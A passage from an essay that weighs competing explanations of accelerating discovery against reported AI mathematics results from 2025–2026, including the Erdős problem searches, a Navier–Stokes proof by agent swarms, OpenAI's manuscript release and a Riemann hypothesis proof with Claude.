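| Amplified humans | What a person can do with tools | Toolmakers use their own tools | Attention and learning time | Only in Vinge's version | Partly, while people set the goals | People with the best tools and training |
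| Networks | What the whole group can work out | Better links spread ideas for better links | Independent information and good institutions | No single one, though the whole might count | Poorly, because nobody plans it | Whoever runs the platforms |

The last column is the least certain, because it depends on who owns the tools.

Mathematics is a good field for comparing these accounts, except the one based on complete information, because a computer can check a proof. As *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains, mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a simple type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematics therefore can't become complete in the way Alarie hopes the law will, though a register of known results could.

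### Old answers to open problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom started a website to catalog them. By September 2026 it contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. "Open" on the site meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution, though somebody might have published one.

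In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems that the site listed as open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had solved ten unsolved problems, and that Bloom replied that it had only found papers containing the solutions. Weil's post has since disappeared. Marcus quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model's value lay in helping people find and connect existing knowledge.

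Easier access to published work explains nearly all of this. The task was easier than finding Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge, because the answers were already in print and nobody had to combine them. Ten at once was still a lot. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site went from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or five or six a month, and some of those were also rediscoveries. But the number of forgotten solutions is limited, and finding one doesn't create another.

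The other accounts explain the circumstances of the search. Better machines made it possible, people chose the problems and checked the papers, and Bloom's site gave everyone the same list. A complete register of solved problems would have made the search unnecessary. Accumulated knowledge explains why the papers existed, but the search added no new theorems.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

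The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, set by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, is to determine whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so it would be a singularity in the sense Vinge took from mathematics, a place where a description fails. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the equations allow this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

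OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which is about a thousand working years for one researcher at the rate Chan and colleagues used, 500,000 tokens per working day. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

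Machine improvement explains the timing of the proof. OpenAI had been training the model only since August 28, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. That isn't self-improvement, because the proof didn't improve the model.

The amplified-humans account explains more of this result than the headline suggests. OpenAI's staff gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that would lead to a proof and others the versions that would lead to a disproof. They also set easier problems, one of which, for a fluid without viscosity, nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other Millennium problems and showed them the solution. Later they collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The staff decided where to use the computing power, which was the scarce input, though they didn't write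 the proof.

The network's contribution is harder to determine. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, one for about every 48,000 tokens they produced, so they did a lot of work between messages. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a single agent on the same budget, and multi-agent experiments mean little without that comparison. Easier access to knowledge explains only part of the result. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, but specialists had been reading the same literature for decades. Accumulated knowledge contributed that literature, which goes back to Jean Leray's work in 1934.

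The human network prompted the effort. OpenAI started after hearing a rumor that turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that if a rumor can trigger an effort on this scale, researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Faster machines could then weaken the network that supplies them with problems, a feedback missing from Heylighen's loop.

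### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had tried about 4,000, so the success rate was about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Most problems therefore didn't need the 10,000 agents used in the Navier–Stokes effort.

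The average result took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures.

This case supports the machine-centered account better than the other cases do, at least on the ability that account requires. One model worked across most of mathematics with almost no direction, but people still chose the problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI released no data on which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell where it falls short.

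Many of the results joined ideas from distant fields, as GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports. That looks like Weitzman's recombination, but Roman Sauer's experience suggests that better access to the literature doesn't fully explain it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a favorite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He was stunned to find the trick, and two papers that used it, in solutions to two unrelated problems. Sauer already knew the trick, but he lacked the knowledge that it would work on those problems, or the time to try it everywhere.

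Access did matter in another way. GeekWeek describes how the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio named two open problems in a YouTube interview. A few days later, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, obtained from a publicly available model. Access depends partly on skill, and here an outsider needed far less of it than before. Amplification explains less of this case, since it isn't clear what the student added beyond choosing the problem.

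The agents hardly worked as a network, but each drew on methods that thousands of mathematicians had published, and Farrell and colleagues would describe the work in those terms. Machines can also evidently produce undiscovered public knowledge as well as find it, because people are having trouble absorbing the results. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams were reading a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, dated November 24, when they noticed a second major result inside it, on how large a circuit has to be to check a list for duplicates. Researchers had been stuck on that question since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced the result, and Zamir thought it unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

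### A person and a machine on the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open for more than 150 years. In Alpöge's account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him, and dozens of its steps left him in awe.

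Alpöge chose the direction, so human amplification explains how the work began. By the end, Claude was doing much of the hard thinking, and that part is explained by machine ability. This description of who did what comes from Alpöge himself, who works for the company that makes Claude.

The argument started from accumulated knowledge, since Alpöge describes it as a descendant of one that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a related problem. Easier access to knowledge could help Claude find such an argument but not extend it. Complete information explains little, because a register of known results lists only what somebody has already proved.

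The human network contributed mostly at the end, when users of the proof checker Lean verified the result. GeekWeek reports that the proof had 17 million lines of code. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says it soon shrank to 300,000 lines, while leading mathematicians were only starting to understand it. People could therefore rely on the theorem before they understood its proof.

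### Counting the famous problems

Four cases can't show how typical they are. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The rate was at least 70 times the earlier average.

The count also tests the common explanation that AI succeeds in mathematics by finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a machine might find one by searching long enough, while a general proof has to cover every case. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) sorted AI's mathematical advances into two categories, one of them counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter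 of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release, though the two samples overlap.

How often a problem is mentioned measures its fame, and famous problems attract the most computing power. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using pairwise comparisons made by several AI models. The October release covered 90 of those 500 problems. Both lists indicate that AI is solving important problems and not just obscure ones.

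Neither list can distinguish between the six accounts, however. djbinder counts problems that AI solved alone together with those that people solved with heavy AI help. The number of famous problems solved per year also can't keep growing, since at the recent rate the other 68 would last little more than a year. Tao describes good open problems as a resource that AI is using up faster than it is renewed, which is the same idea as Thorstad's fishing pond. Defector explains that people had been thinking of new conjectures while they struggled with old ones. If machines remove that struggle, new questions will have to come from somebody or something else.

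People foresaw the general direction better than the timing. In December 2025, Tao told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within the next few years. But a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment that thezvi quotes.

### Observations that separate the accounts

Results that use no overlooked literature would be evidence against easier access to existing work as the main cause. Such results are hard to identify, because a specialist has to check whether each important step of a proof has an earlier source. For example, OpenAI first said that the problems it solved in August had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It changed the wording after experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent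 papers without proper citation.

The answer is mixed for an October result on the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the paper introduces a new method but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Retrieval could supply the two methods but not a way to combine them. The same test applies to the steps in the full proof that left Alpöge in awe. If specialists find no earlier source for those steps, better access to existing knowledge can't explain them.

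Results reached without human direction would distinguish machine self-improvement from amplified humans. OpenAI's staff redirected their agents during the Navier–Stokes effort, and Alpöge guided Claude through the first part of the Riemann proof. The October papers apparently needed only a prompt, but OpenAI published the prompts for just ten of them. According to Engadget, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can repeat the results with the released model. A computer check of the proofs can't settle his doubt, which is about how they were produced.

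Most mathematicians who use AI stay much more involved in the work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. A stricter test of independence would be whether machines can choose questions whose answers mathematicians want.

A website called Left to Solve comes a little closer to that. Volunteers connect their own AI agents, which pick from a list of tens of thousands of problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports 2,616 solutions within days of the site's opening on November 26. Many of the problems are minor ones about sequences of whole numbers, and some agents proved mistranslated statements. The site is also a network, but twice as many agents would solve only about twice as many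 problems. A network account requires agents whose results help the others solve problems they couldn't have solved separately.

Some results do feed into others. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that after OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's in May, people adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. This supports the account in which progress comes from accumulated knowledge, whether people or AI produce it.

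An intelligence explosion requires a longer loop, in which faster mathematics speeds up AI research. The most direct route would be a theorem that reduces the amount of computation AI needs. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in AI, and one of OpenAI's October results lowered the exponent that describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrix, from about 2.37 to 2.25. But the exponent describes extremely large matrices, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at every size that anyone uses. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a comment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

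In a smaller result, an AI system has already helped speed up its own training. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* notes that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, sped up some of Google's AI training by about 1%, including training for AlphaEvolve itself. This would show an explosion only if each such gain helped find another at least as large.

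The skills behind the theorems might matter more than the theorems themselves. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". The mathematical results can't confirm this. Evidence would have to come from AI research itself, and Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that Claude leads is a start.

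### Why other fields may differ

Mathematical results can be checked faster than results in most sciences. After the 88-hour search for the Navier–Stokes proof, another AI model needed only 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and have the computer check it, whereas a drug trial can take years to produce one answer.

In physics, too, experiments are a bottleneck that faster thinking can't remove. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. By itself this is weak evidence of a limit, since the Navier–Stokes agents used about 325 times as many tokens. But however many tokens a machine used, it might produce several consistent theories, and physicists would need an experiment to choose between them.

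Software security lies between mathematics and laboratory science, because a program can test whether an attack works. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, finds that reports of security flaws have risen sharply, while the number of flaws that attackers exploit has risen much more slowly. The extra discoveries are real, but they seem to matter less on average, which a count of discoveries would not show.

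Some ideas in AI research can be tested quickly with code and small models, but others need a trial at full scale. If small tests predict full-scale results well, AI research could speed up much as mathematics has. Otherwise, better mathematicians would mostly give developers more ideas to test on the same chips.
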